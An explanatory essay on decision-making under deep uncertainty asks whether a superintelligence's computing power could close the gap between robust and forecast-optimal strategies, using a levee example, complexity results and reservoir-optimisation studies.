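# Can Massive Computation Make Robust Strategies Nearly as Good as Forecast-Optimal Ones?

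## What is a robust strategy, and what is it compared with?

A robust strategy is a plan that performs acceptably across a wide range of possible futures. Planners want one when they cannot rely on a forecast. A coastal city has to decide what to build now without knowing how far the sea will rise over the next eighty years, and a water agency has to do the same without knowing how dry its region will become. A robust plan usually falls short of the best plan for the future that actually occurs. If the city prepares for a large rise and the sea rises only a little, it has paid for a taller levee (a flood embankment) than it needed.

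A planner with enormous computing power, in the extreme case a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human), could search through many more strategies and simulate many more futures than analysts do today. How much of that shortfall this would remove depends on where the shortfall comes from and on what the robust strategy is compared with. People use "the optimal strategy" for at least three different things, and a robust strategy may do much worse than one of them but better than another.

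### From prediction to exploration

The practice of testing plans against many simulated futures took shape at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research institute in California, and grew out of criticism of computer models. *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992), a note for the US Army, describes an invented case in which military chiefs commission a combat simulation to settle their arguments over what to buy. The program grows to several million lines of code and needs hundreds of thousands of inputs, so its operators can run only a few cases. Critics then find cases in which a small change in input changes the result greatly. The project becomes unmanageable and fails, and work on a successor begins at once.

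Bankes attributed such failures to the lack of experimental checks, not to the models' size or clumsy programming. Engineers had used primitive tools to write very large programs that simulated wind tunnels and nuclear explosions well, and they could check those predictions against experiments. Nobody can run repeated experiments on a third world war to check a combat model. A model that cannot be checked this way can still be useful, as long as nobody treats its output as a forecast.

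His alternative was exploratory modeling, in which an analyst runs a simulation many times under different assumptions. Each run is a computational experiment that shows what one set of assumptions implies. The analyst looks for conclusions that hold across all the plausible models. Bankes saw from the start that analysts would have to sample these models and use judgement about where to look, since their number is generally infinite. Even one uncertain input may require a great many runs, because in a nonlinear model a smooth change in the input can make the output jump. He expected an imperfect picture that improves gradually with more runs. Bankes took the argument to a wider readership the next year with *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), in the journal *Operations Research*.

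A decade later, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, built on this foundation a method for choosing policies under deep uncertainty, in which analysts do not know the right model of the world or the probabilities of the possible futures, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on them. Their definition also covers disagreement about how to value the outcomes. Such disagreement matters a good deal in politics, but the losses discussed here arise even when everyone wants the same thing.

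Lempert and colleagues argue against "predict-then-act", an approach that grew out of the decision analysis of the 1960s. The analyst lists the possible consequences of each option, gives each consequence a value and a likelihood, and picks the option with the best average. Lempert and colleagues accept that this is the only logically consistent basis for a decision where its assumptions hold. But they object that nobody knows the likelihoods for the distant future, and that when several parties have a stake, each will favour the probabilities that support the policy it already wanted.

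So they reversed the order of work. The analyst starts with a candidate plan, and a computer searches for futures in which it fails. If the search finds any, people amend the plan and test it again. If a long search finds none, the case for the plan is stronger. The simulated futures used in the test are called a scenario ensemble. Lempert and colleagues advise analysts to err on the side of including far-fetched futures, because the method goes wrong mainly when the ensemble is not diverse enough. Analysts can remove an absurd future later, but if they leave out a future in which the plan fails, the search cannot find that failure.

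In *Tough enough?* (2020), the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early application in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for low-carbon technology, and the two together. The model had too many possible combinations of parameter values to test them all, so a search algorithm selected 1,611 to represent the rest. The analysts then narrowed the comparison to the five parameters that mattered most. The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if, for instance, energy users differed in their preferences and new technologies got cheaper as more people adopted them. The method's last step is to search the wider set of combinations for futures that would overturn the recommendation.

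### Regret, and what counts as good enough

Analysts usually judge whether a plan does "acceptably" by its regret, which is the difference, in one particular future, between the strategy's result and the best result any available strategy could have achieved. Lempert and colleagues imagine people in the future comparing what they got with what a planner with perfect foresight would have given them. Some analysts divide regret by the best achievable result, arguing that losing $100 matters more when the best strategy earns $200 than when it earns $1 million.

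For example, a city might have to choose between two levees. A high levee costs 100 and holds whatever happens. A low levee costs 60, but the city also suffers 200 in flood damage if the sea rises a lot.

| | Cost if the sea rises a little | Cost if the sea rises a lot | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| High levee | 100 (regret 40) | 100 (regret 0) | 40 |
| Low levee | 60 (regret 0) | 260 (regret 160) | 160 |

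The minimax-regret rule, which goes back to the statistician L. J. Savage among others, picks the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. Here it picks the high levee, whose largest regret is 40 rather than 160, without requiring an estimate of how likely a large rise is.

Minimax regret is easily confused with maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, stresses that the two agree only in special cases. They agree in the levee table, but they would not if the flood damage were 70 instead of 200. The low levee's worst cost would then be 130, so maximin would still choose the high levee. But the low levee's largest regret would fall to 30, so minimax regret would choose the low one. Regret counts the money wasted on an unneeded levee as a loss, which maximin ignores.

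Manski also points out that all these rules account only for the states of the world that the planner thinks possible. If the real future holds something nobody conceived of, regret could exceed the calculated maximum of 40.

Lempert and colleagues ask for small regret over a wide range of futures, without requiring minimax regret. This is closer to what Herbert Simon called satisficing, which means accepting an option that clears a set threshold instead of holding out for the best. If a city tolerates a regret of 50, only the high levee passes in both futures. At a tolerance of 30 neither levee does, and at 200 both do. The choice therefore depends heavily on the threshold, but Mogensen and Thorstad could find no account from the method's founders of how to set it. They suppose that decision makers must supply their own.

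The phrase "a wide range" raises a similar difficulty. Martin Starr's domain criterion, which influenced this school, scores each option by the share of possible probabilities for which it is best. The high levee has the lower average cost whenever the chance of a large rise exceeds 0.2, so it is best over four fifths of the scale from 0 to 1. But this gives equal weight to equal stretches of that scale, which is itself a judgement about how likely each probability is. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether the appeal of robust satisficing in general depends on a hidden judgement of this kind, even though deep uncertainty was supposed to leave no basis for one. Robust strategies can still be useful, but whether a strategy counts as "robust" always depends on someone's choice of which futures to include and how to count them.

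### Three meanings of "forecast-optimal"

A forecast-optimal strategy is the best strategy for a given forecast, and everything turns on which forecast that is.

The most demanding benchmark is perfect foresight, the result of a planner who knows which future will occur. Suppose the true chance of a large rise is 0.1. A city with perfect foresight would build the high levee when a large rise is coming and the low levee otherwise, at an average cost of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 60 = 64.

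A more modest benchmark is the optimum under the true probabilities. Here the planner knows that the chance is 0.1 but not what will happen, and so has to build the same levee either way. The high levee costs 100 and the low one costs 60 + 0.1 × 200 = 80 on average, so the planner builds the low one. The robust choice costs 100, which is 20 more than this benchmark and 36 more than the average cost with perfect foresight.

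In symbols, write c(x, f) for the cost of strategy x in future f, and E for the average over futures, weighted by their true probabilities. The two benchmarks differ only in the order of two operations:

- Perfect foresight: E[minₓ c(x, f)]. The planner sees the future, then picks the cheapest strategy for it.
- Optimum under the true probabilities: minₓ E[c(x, f)]. The planner picks one strategy, then the future arrives.

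The difference between them is the expected value of perfect information, here 80 − 64 = 16. It can't be negative, because a planner with foresight can ignore that foresight and do the same thing in every future. *Scenario-based Stochastic Constraint Programming* (2009) interprets it as the most anyone should spend on gathering information about the uncertain world. *Efficient Stochastic Programming in Julia* (2019) treats it as the value of having an accurate forecast.

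Real planners, who have neither foresight nor the true probabilities, commonly act as though their best estimate were correct. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) calls this "as-if optimization", and *Structural models for policy-making* (2021) describes it as the predominant practice. Its defenders cite theorems about what happens as data accumulate without limit, but these theorems do not show that the practice works well with the limited data a planner has.

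A robust strategy can beat this kind of optimum. Suppose the city's experts put the chance of a large rise at 0.1 when it is really 0.4. Acting on their estimate, the city builds the low levee and pays 60 + 0.4 × 200 = 140 on average, whereas the high levee would have cost 100.

| Average cost | True chance 0.1 | True chance 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 64 | 76 |
| Optimum under the true probabilities | 80 (low levee) | 100 (high levee) |
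| Optimum under an estimate of 0.1 | 80 (low levee) | 140 (low levee) |
| Robust choice by minimax regret | 100 (high levee) | 100 (high levee) |

The robust choice costs 20 more than the forecast-based plan when the estimate is right and saves 40 when it is this wrong. A planner cannot tell from the table which case to expect. An error in the estimate changes the decision only if it crosses the break-even point of 0.2. If the truth were 0.15, the low levee would still be cheaper, so the error would do no harm.

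A planner with correct probabilities can still choose badly by planning only for the average future. Suppose a small rise is 0.3 metres, a large one is 1.3 metres, and the low levee holds back 0.8 metres. If the true chance of a large rise is 0.4, the average rise is 0.7 metres, which the low levee withstands. A city that plans for the average therefore builds the low levee and again pays 140. That is 40 more than the optimum costs under the same probabilities, and specialists call this difference the value of the stochastic solution. *Dynamic Carbon Intensity Indicator (CII) Management in Stochastic Tramp Shipping Market* (2025) explains that, in general, for a planner who maximizes payoffs, perfect foresight does at least as well as the optimum under the true probabilities, which does at least as well as the plan for the average future. *Multi-Objective Planning for Healthcare Facility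 Resilience* (Toplu-Tutay, Hasenbein and colleagues, 2026) compares the same three for flood protection at Texas hospitals and nursing homes, where planning for average flood depths leads to serious underinvestment.

### Four parts of the gap

The robust levee costs 36 more than planning with perfect foresight when the true chance of a large rise is 0.1. One can split such a gap into four parts by removing the perfect-foresight planner's advantages one at a time until only the real planner's abilities remain.

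| Part of the gap | What the planner lacks | How to calculate it, in average cost | Levee case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Knowledge of which future will occur | Optimum under the true probabilities, minus perfect foresight | 80 − 64 = 16 |
| Model error | The true model or the true probabilities | Best robust strategy for all plausible futures, minus the optimum under the true probabilities | 100 − 80 = 20 |
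| Sampling error | Enough simulated futures | Best robust strategy for the scenario ensemble in use, minus the best for all plausible futures | 0 |
| Search error | The best strategy for that ensemble | Strategy that the planner actually found, minus the best for the ensemble | 0 |

Each line starts at the cost where the line above it ended, so the four parts always add up to the whole gap. In the levee case, sampling error and search error are zero because two futures and two strategies give only four combinations, which anyone can check by hand. A regional water plan may have thousands of strategies and no natural limit on the number of futures, so neither error is likely to disappear on its own.

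Missing information and model error can't be negative, but sampling error and search error can be, by luck. Suppose the city's ensemble happened to contain no future with a large rise. The low levee would then look perfect, and the city would build it. If the true chance of a large rise were 0.1, the levee's average cost would be 80, and the sampling error would be −20, exactly cancelling the model error. If the true chance were 0.4, the same oversight would cost 40. So a small gap in one case is weak evidence that the analysis was good.

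The size of the model error also depends on the planner's rule, even when planners know equally little about the sea. In the variant with flood damage of 70 and a true chance of 0.1, the low levee is the true optimum, with an average cost of 67. A planner who uses minimax regret chooses it and loses nothing to model error, while one who uses maximin chooses the high levee and loses 33.

The strategy space, meaning the set of strategies the planner can consider, matters even more. Suppose the city can also build nothing, which costs nothing if the sea rises a little and 400 if it rises a lot. The minimax regret choice is still the high levee, at a cost of 100. But at a true chance of 0.1, the optimum is now to build nothing, at an average cost of 40, and perfect foresight costs only 10. The robust strategy's gap from perfect foresight therefore grows from 36 to 90, even though the city builds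 the same levee. Of that 90, 30 is due to missing information and 60 to model error.

New options can also shrink the gap. Suppose the coast divides into ten equal stretches, each with its own levee and its own share of the costs and damage. The minimax-regret plan then builds high on eight stretches and low on two, which reduces the largest regret from 40 to 32. Manski derives this kind of diversification for a planner who can give different treatments to different parts of a population. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) similarly notes that a planner who may randomize can achieve a smaller maximum regret than one who must choose a single option. At a true chance of 0.1, the mixed plan costs 96 on average, so model error drops from 20 to 16, while missing information stays at 16. A levee that crews could raise later would change the figures again.

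Decision theory usually takes the list of options as given. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, argues that much of the contribution of applied work on deep uncertainty comes earlier, in helping people decide which options and which distinctions between futures to include in the decision table. In the levee case, those choices moved the gap from 36 to anywhere between 32 and 90, with no new information about the sea.

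## Why might a superintelligence's computing power close the gap?

If the gap depends so heavily on which options the planner considers, a planner who could consider far more of them, and test each one on far more futures, might remove most of it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human analysts test few strategies on few futures.
2. Good robust strategies are rare and hard to find.
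3. A superintelligence could examine vastly more strategies and futures.
4. Therefore its robust strategies would lose little compared with forecast-optimal ones.

### What human analysts leave untested

Kozlova, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Multichoice Modeling*, argue that analysts have become good at exploring uncertainty but are much worse at exploring decisions. Lempert and colleagues' method, for example, usually compares a limited set of candidate strategies. Kozlova and colleagues give the example of a carmaker planning its battery supply. The firm has to decide whether to make or buy batteries, which chemistries to use, whether to own mines, how much stock to hold and what contracts to sign. These choices could combine into thousands of strategies, and firms never evaluate most of them or even write them down.

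Analysts also economize on futures, as Robalino and Lempert did with their 1,611 combinations of parameter values.

Kozlova and colleagues propose drawing both the choices and the uncertain conditions at random and simulating them together. To compare complete strategies, they recommend at least 100 runs times the number of possible strategies times one more than the number of uncertain factors. Twenty yes-or-no choices that combine freely, with nine uncertain factors, would take about a billion runs. Ten more choices would raise that to about a trillion, so computing power does limit this kind of analysis. Kozlova and colleagues tried the approach on a factory upgrade, a company's acquisition strategy and a mortgage, and report that it can reveal strategies that nobody had recognized as alternatives at the outset.

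The claim that good strategies are rare is harder to establish. Kozlova and colleagues borrow the idea of a rugged landscape from research on business strategy. Each combination of choices is a location, and the height of the ground is how well that combination performs. A planner who improves one choice at a time can reach the highest peak if the choices don't interact, but may end up on a lower one if they do. For instance, a levee that crews can raise later is no better than an ordinary one unless someone monitors the sea, and monitoring is useless if nobody can act on it, so an analyst who tried each idea alone would reject both.

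Interaction makes the search harder but doesn't determine how rare good combinations are, and the argument depends heavily on their rarity. If a share q of all strategies is good enough, the probability of finding at least one in n random picks is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When one strategy in ten is good enough, an analyst who tries fifty will almost certainly find one, so a superintelligence would add little. When it is one in a million, a thousand tries have about a 0.1% chance of success, and five million have a 99% chance. When it is one in 10³⁰, random trials would almost certainly fail on any existing computer. Computing power therefore makes the most difference between these extremes, unless the planner can search more efficiently than by random trials.

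The premise about superintelligence is partly a matter of definition. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses the word for something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large computing power and memory, that still obeys the laws of physics. By assumption, such a planner could run the trillion simulations. Whether anyone will build one soon is a separate dispute. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), for example, rejects the common expectation that general superintelligence will arrive shortly after AI systems take over AI research.

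None of these writers draws this conclusion, which is an inference from the premises. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comes close to it. The page uses the analogy of the chess program Stockfish. A spectator can't predict Stockfish's moves but can easily predict that it will win. Similarly, the smarter an AI is, the easier it should be to predict that it will reach whatever outcome it is steering towards. But Stockfish knows all the rules of chess, whereas planners want robust strategies because they don't know all the rules of the situation they face.

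### How many plans there are

The number of strategies grows fastest when a plan includes instructions for responding to events. Suppose a city reviews its levee every ten years. At each review it can leave the levee alone, repair it or raise it, and by the next review it will have seen the sea rise either fast or slowly. A complete contingency plan specifies an action for every possible sequence of observations. It needs one action for the first review, two for the second and four for the third, or 2^T − 1 actions over T reviews. With three options for each, there are 3^(2^T − 1) plans.

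| Reviews | Contingency plans | Histories to consider in dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 7 |
| 3 | 2,187 | 43 |
| 4 | about 14 million | 259 |
| 5 | about 6 × 10¹⁴ | 1,555 |
| 6 | about 10³⁰ | 9,331 |

Each extra review squares the number of plans and then triples it. A computer testing a billion billion plans per second would finish all the plans for five reviews in less than a millisecond but need about 36,000 years for six. A machine a million times faster would finish six reviews in two weeks but need about 10²⁹ years for seven.

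Speed alone therefore helps very little, and planners depend on shortcuts. The best known is dynamic programming, which starts from the last review and works backwards. For each history the city might have by then, the planner compares the three actions and keeps the cheapest. The planner then moves to the review before, already knowing what it costs to continue from each outcome, and repeats the comparison until it reaches the present. A history has to include the city's actions as well as its observations, because repairing a levee and raising it have different results. Even so, six reviews involve only 9,331 histories. The planner rejects a bad action once, rather than again in every complete plan that contains it.

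The computation shrinks further if the past matters only through the present condition of the levee and the sea. With 100 possible conditions, six reviews require at most 600 comparisons, and that number grows only in proportion to the number of reviews.

This shortcut suits a planner who minimizes average loss under known probabilities, but it often fails for one who wants a plan that does well under several rival sets of probabilities. The plan's average loss under each set combines its results across many histories, so the best action after one history can depend on what the plan does after the others.

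It also loses much of its power when the planner can't observe the condition that matters. A water agency can read its reservoir's level from a gauge, but it has to infer from years of rainfall whether the climate has become drier. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) compares these two situations. If the planner observes the condition fully, the work of finding an optimal plan grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the planner observes it only in part, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists for such problems, though nobody has proved it.

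Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also found that splitting even the fully observed problem among huge numbers of processors probably can't make solving it dramatically faster. They found, too, that under partial observation, even unlimited computation in advance probably can't enable a planner to act optimally afterwards with only modest computation and memory.

Multistage stochastic programs, in which a planner makes some decisions now and others after events unfold, are also hard to solve. Dyer and Stougie (2006), in *Computational Complexity of Stochastic Programming Problems*, proved that two-stage problems are #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting every solution to a difficult combinatorial puzzle. They also showed that some multistage problems are PSPACE-hard, though their proof covers cases where early decisions change the probabilities of later events.

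These theorems support the argument from search by making it likely that human planners, who compare only a handful of candidates, are some distance from the best plan. They also weaken it by making it unlikely that a superintelligence could find the exact optimum for every large problem. But the theorems are about worst cases and exact optima, and the argument needs only a plan that is nearly as good as the best one. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player after examining a tiny fraction of the possible games.

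### An option that nobody had listed

Search can find new options as well as pick the best one from a list. In the levee case, suppose a search through designs finds a low levee that costs 60 to build, the same as the ordinary one, but that crews can raise later for 55. If the sea rises only a little, the city pays 60. If the sea rises a lot and the warning comes in time, the city raises the levee and pays 115 in total.

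| | Cost if the sea rises a little | Cost if the sea rises a lot | Largest regret | Average cost at a true chance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High levee | 100 (regret 40) | 100 (regret 0) | 40 | 100 |
| Low levee | 60 (regret 0) | 260 (regret 160) | 160 | 80 |
| Low levee, raised after a timely warning | 60 (regret 0) | 115 (regret 15) | 15 | 65.5 |

The minimax-regret rule now picks the levee that crews can raise, and the largest regret falls from 40 to 15. If the true chance of a large rise is 0.1, the average cost is 65.5, compared with 64 under perfect foresight, so the gap shrinks from 36 to 1.5. More generally, if that chance is p, the average cost is 60 + 55p with the new levee and 60 + 40p under perfect foresight. The difference is 15p, which is at most 15.

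The city also needs a much less accurate forecast than before. The new levee has a lower average cost than the high one as long as the chance of a large rise is below about 0.73. The experts' mistake of estimating 0.1 when the true chance was 0.4 would now make no difference.

With only the two original levees, 16 of the gap came from missing information, and it seemed that no computer could reduce it. That part is now 1.5, although the planner knows no more about the sea on the day construction starts. Most of the 16 came from having to choose, once and for all, between two designs. The city's loss of 20 from model error has gone too, because the robust rule and the true probabilities now lead to the same levee. So when an analyst calculates the "irreducible" part of a gap from a short list of options, most of it may be due to the list being short.

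Kozlova and colleagues give a reason to expect analysts to miss options like this. A long-standing idea in real options theory, a branch of finance, is that flexibility built into a design can be valuable because it allows a delayed response. But in practice, real options models often value a single kind of flexibility specified in advance, such as the choice of when to invest.

The example favours search because it assumes a timely warning, and a late one would leave the city behind a low levee. It also assumes that the planner's search included designs that change over time. A computer that tested a million heights between the low levee and the high one would never find a levee that changes height. Someone, or some program, has to think of such designs and add them to the search.

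New options can also widen the gap, as the option of building nothing did, because a planner with perfect foresight can use them too. Searching more options cannot make the best robust strategy worse by the rule used to choose it, but that strategy may not get closer to the perfect-foresight benchmark, which can improve at the same time.

### Plans that do not need a forecast

In an essay on the website of the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson try to show that some abilities are limited no matter how intelligent the planner is. They rely mainly on chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. The atmosphere is the standard example. Weather forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days detailed simulations are less accurate than a guess based on the historical record for that place.

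Better measurement extends such forecasts only slowly. If errors grew tenfold every five days, instruments ten times as accurate would extend the useful forecast by five days, and instruments a thousand times as accurate by only fifteen. Heninger and Johnson conclude that intelligence has diminishing returns in chaotic systems, since nobody can measure the present perfectly.

They allow that intelligence could still help in simpler chaotic systems, where it is possible to predict how often each kind of outcome will occur. A superintelligence might do this better than people can. A planner who got those frequencies right would have the true probabilities, and only the loss from missing information would remain. In more complicated systems, the frequencies themselves change unpredictably, so even they can't be forecast.

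Readers of the essay replied that people can plan without first making a prediction. One argued that a sensible person would ask a superintelligence for plans that solve the problem, and it would find ones that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. Another pointed out that people already cope with the weather by preparing for whatever comes as well as by forecasting it. This is very close to a robust strategy. The levee that crews can raise is an example, since the city never has to predict the sea level eighty years ahead.

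Others objected that the argument from chaos would also imply that people cannot carry out long plans, yet they do so in the same chaotic world. A superintelligence would do little better than people only if people had already found nearly all the regularity there is to find, and that does not follow from chaos theory alone.

Some critics added that a planner can often control what it cannot predict. For example, rapid vibration can hold upright a pendulum that would otherwise swing chaotically. But this kind of control requires constantly acting on the system. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) notes that people can influence the weather to some extent by seeding clouds, but that controlling it would require daily adjustments as new uncertainties grew. A city can't easily adjust a sea wall every day, so the reply is much more persuasive for problems that allow frequent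 adjustment.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022) expect the error of any forecast to grow with its horizon until the most sophisticated model does no better than a simple rule of thumb. To apply this to long-term strategy, they imagine two firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers and the other run entirely by AI. The AI chief executive might follow a strategy so intricate that only an enormous tree of moves and countermoves could explain it. They see little evidence that such strategies would help outside games, because real events are too unpredictable.

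Barak and Edelman support this with Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, members of parliament about 0.7, and doctors about 1.2. If processing information quickly were the key to leading large organizations, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about 3 standard deviations above average.

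AI Impacts suggests that the scores could reflect a trade-off between intelligence and other traits a chief executive needs, such as charisma. It also points out that chaos reduces the benefit of each further increase in intelligence but need not reduce the skill needed to perform as well as possible, because finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system is itself difficult. On this reading, Barak and Edelman have shown that a superintelligence's advantage may be smaller than people expect, but not that it is close to zero. The scores also cover only the range of human ability, so they are weak evidence about a planner that could run a trillion simulations.

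The objection applies mainly to strategies that depend on a long chain of predictions. It is much weaker against a search for strategies that work whatever happens, which can be simple. Finding the levee that crews can raise might take a long search, but anyone can check it with a few lines of arithmetic. Barak and Edelman themselves note that verifying a solution is generally easier than finding one, and they think AI could usefully advise human leaders by simulating the effects of their decisions.

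In his 2026 essay *2023*, the policy writer Dean Ball imagines a dry planet that is about to acquire rain. He argues that no intelligence could work out exactly where its rivers and lakes will lie in fifty years any faster than the planet itself produces them, an example of what the scientist Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. *What if superintelligence is just weak?*, a reply to Ball, objects that an AI would only have to be better than humans, not omniscient, to overpower humanity. That may be true of a conflict, but a planner could outdo every human and still fall far short of perfect foresight. Ball's planet is a better test of the argument from search. A settler who only wants a dry house can probably just build on high ground, but one who wants to build a port needs an exact map of the future rivers.

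### More search through the same model

Ball also argues that people seldom improve their models of the world just by thinking harder. They test ideas and see what happens, which takes time and often money. This objection is harder to answer with the argument from search, because a simulation contains only what its builders put into it. For instance, when Kozlova and colleagues have no information about probabilities, they start from the neutral assumption that every value in a range is equally likely. A trillion runs would show the consequences of that assumption very precisely, but not whether it is correct.

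*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who writes that there is usually a point in time beyond which more computing power does not help forecasters, because uncertainty dominates. *The Structure of Opacity*, a 2025 essay, lists several barriers that even a superintelligence would face. The pattern it needs may not exist, may be irrelevant to the question, may be missing from the data, or may take too much computation to work out. Faster computers directly address only the last of these barriers.

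In the levee example, this could undo the gain from search. Suppose the riverbank is softer than the engineers believe, so that raising the levee would really cost 150 instead of 55. In a large rise the city would then pay 210, and its regret would be 110, much worse than the maximum of 40 with the high levee. The planner would still calculate a largest regret of 15. The planner could discover the mistake with a few test borings, but not by simulating more levees with the same figure of 55.

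## How far has more computing improved robust strategies so far?

Water planners have used supercomputers for more than a decade to search for better ways to run reservoirs and buy water. Their results give some idea of how much additional searching can help.

### How a computer searches for an operating rule

A reservoir operator decides every day how much water to release. A full reservoir generates more electricity and protects against drought, but has no room to hold back a flood. Dynamic programming works well for one small reservoir, but with several, the number of possible conditions grows too fast. If an analyst divides each reservoir's storage into 100 levels, four reservoirs have 100 million combinations for every day of the year. Dynamic programming also handles only one objective at a time, and it can't use an observation, such as yesterday's inflow, unless the analyst models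 how that quantity behaves.

Direct policy search gets round these problems by looking for a good rule instead of working out the best action in every condition. Giuliani, Quinn and colleagues, in *Scalable multi-objective control for large scale water resources systems under uncertainty*, use a version with four steps:

1. The analyst writes the operating rule as a function with adjustable parameters. Its inputs are things the operator can observe, such as the date and the water in storage, and its outputs are the releases.
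2. A computer simulates the reservoirs under that rule, day by day, over one or more series of inflows.
3. The computer scores the result on each objective, for instance electricity, flood damage and water shortage.
4. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the parameter settings that scored well, combines and randomly alters them to produce new ones, and returns to step 2. It may do this millions of times.

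Giuliani and colleagues build the function out of smooth bumps. The decision for dam k is

uₖ = Σᵢ wᵢₖ · exp(−Σⱼ (Iⱼ − cᵢⱼ)² / bᵢⱼ²),

where Iⱼ is the j-th observation. Each bump i has a centre c and a width b for every observation, and a weight w for every dam. A bump counts most when the observations are close to its centre, so the rule works like a list of typical situations with a release for each, blended together. With enough bumps, such a function can come as close as the analyst wants to the best rule that uses the same observations. But more bumps mean more parameters to search, and an evolutionary algorithm gives no guarantee of finding the best settings.

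With several objectives, usually no single rule is best. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The rules that no other rule dominates form the Pareto front. Moving from one rule on the front to another always means giving something up, such as generating less electricity to lower the risk of flooding.

Analysts often compare searches by hypervolume, a single number that scores the whole set of rules a search finds. Suppose a search finds two rules, each scored from 0 to 1 for electricity and for flood safety. One scores 0.9 and 0.3, the other 0.5 and 0.7. On a graph, each rule covers the rectangle of all results that it equals or beats, and together the two cover an area of 0.47. If the best known set contains these two rules and a third that scores 0.8 and 0.6, it covers 0.56, so the first set's hypervolume is 0.47/0.56, or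 84%. With three objectives, the area becomes a volume. A search that scores 100% has matched the best known set, which may still fall short of the best possible one.

### Half a million processors in Texas

Reed and Hadka (2014), in *Evolving many‐objective water management to exploit exascale computing*, tested how well this kind of search can use more processors. They applied it to the water supply of a city in the Lower Rio Grande Valley, at the southern tip of Texas. The city can buy a share of the water flowing into a reservoir, lease water from farmers at prices that change every month, or pay a fee each January to fix the price of a given volume for the year (Gaynor, 2014, *Many problems, many objectives*). The search looks for combinations of these options that keep down the cost, the risk of running short, the surplus, the number of unused transfers and the number of leases over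 ten years.

Patrick Reed's first attempt at the problem, in 2007, took months of computing. In the 2014 test, the algorithm ran for 20 minutes on between 512 and 524,288 processor cores. A single core would need about 20 years to do the work of the largest run. The whole experiment used 2,000 years of computing time.

Adding processors to an ordinary search wouldn't have achieved this. In such a search, one master processor sends candidate plans to the others, which simulate them and return the scores. Giuliani and colleagues explain that the master's own work and the time spent on communication limit the speed-up, so it levels off as the number of processors grows. Reed and Hadka instead ran several searches in parallel, each with its own master. When one search stagnated, a controller could pass it good solutions from the others. They found that this made the search much more reliable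 as well as faster, and their theoretical analysis suggests it would keep scaling on machines with millions of cores.

This is good evidence that computing power can reduce search error on a problem that most earlier methods couldn't handle. But the city using a more reliable algorithm could benefit a lot or only a little. The Red River is a better case for judging the effect on floods and electricity.

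### Four reservoirs on the Red River

Giuliani and colleagues applied the same kind of search to four large dams in the Red River basin in northern Vietnam. At the time of the study, the dams' power stations made up 44% of the country's generating capacity. The dams also protect Hanoi from monsoon floods and supply water to farms in the delta. The rule uses six observations (the day of the year, the storage in each of the four reservoirs, and the previous day's total inflow). Each bump therefore has 16 parameters (six centres, six widths and four weights), so the rule's 176 parameters describe eleven bumps. The problem is too complex for dynamic programming, so the team had no exact solution to compare its results with.

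Learned models helped make the search feasible. The team used neural networks to estimate the water level in Hanoi and the water shortage in the delta, instead of simulating in detail the delta's hundreds of rivers and canals, with their culverts, sluice gates and pumps. Simulating 20 years then took about a second. However, any error in the networks affects every simulation.

In the first experiment, the team tuned rules to the inflows recorded between 1990 and 2010. They compared groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 cooperating searches. Each search had 512 processors and could test a million rules. The team repeated every experiment from 50 random starting points, which took 1.5 billion simulations and 350,000 computing hours in total.

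On this problem, extra computing mainly made results more reliable, and the least successful runs improved the most. Nearly every run reached at least 70% of the highest hypervolume, and with groups of 16 searches, even the worst run passed 78%. Part of the improvement must come from more search, since a group of 16 tested eight times as many rules as a group of 2. Giuliani and colleagues concluded that with 16 searches they had not needed 50 repetitions.

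The team then tested these rules on 50 synthetic inflow series, each 20 years long. The series kept the statistical patterns of the recorded flows but included plausible inflows outside the historical range. For each objective, the team judged each rule by its result in the worst of the 50 series, because people in the basin were extremely averse to risk, especially from floods. The rules did far worse than they had on the historical record. A second search tuned rules to the worst of the 50 series from the start and recovered part of the loss.

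| Average change | Rules tuned to history: worst series compared with history | Robust rules compared with rules tuned to history, both in the worst series |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 11% worse | 2.4% better |
| Flood damage in Hanoi | 899% worse | 65% better |
| Water shortage in the delta | 347% worse | 44% better |

If these averages applied to a single rule, flood damage of 1 on the historical record would rise to about 10 in the worst series, and the robust search would reduce it to 3.5. The jump from 1 to 10 exaggerates the harm done by tuning to history, because the worst of 50 series is likely to contain bigger floods than the one series that happened, and any rule would do worse in those. The drop from 10 to 3.5 is a fairer measure, since both sets of rules were tested on the same floods. But the robust rules were scored on the series they were tuned to, so the gain could be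 smaller on new ones.

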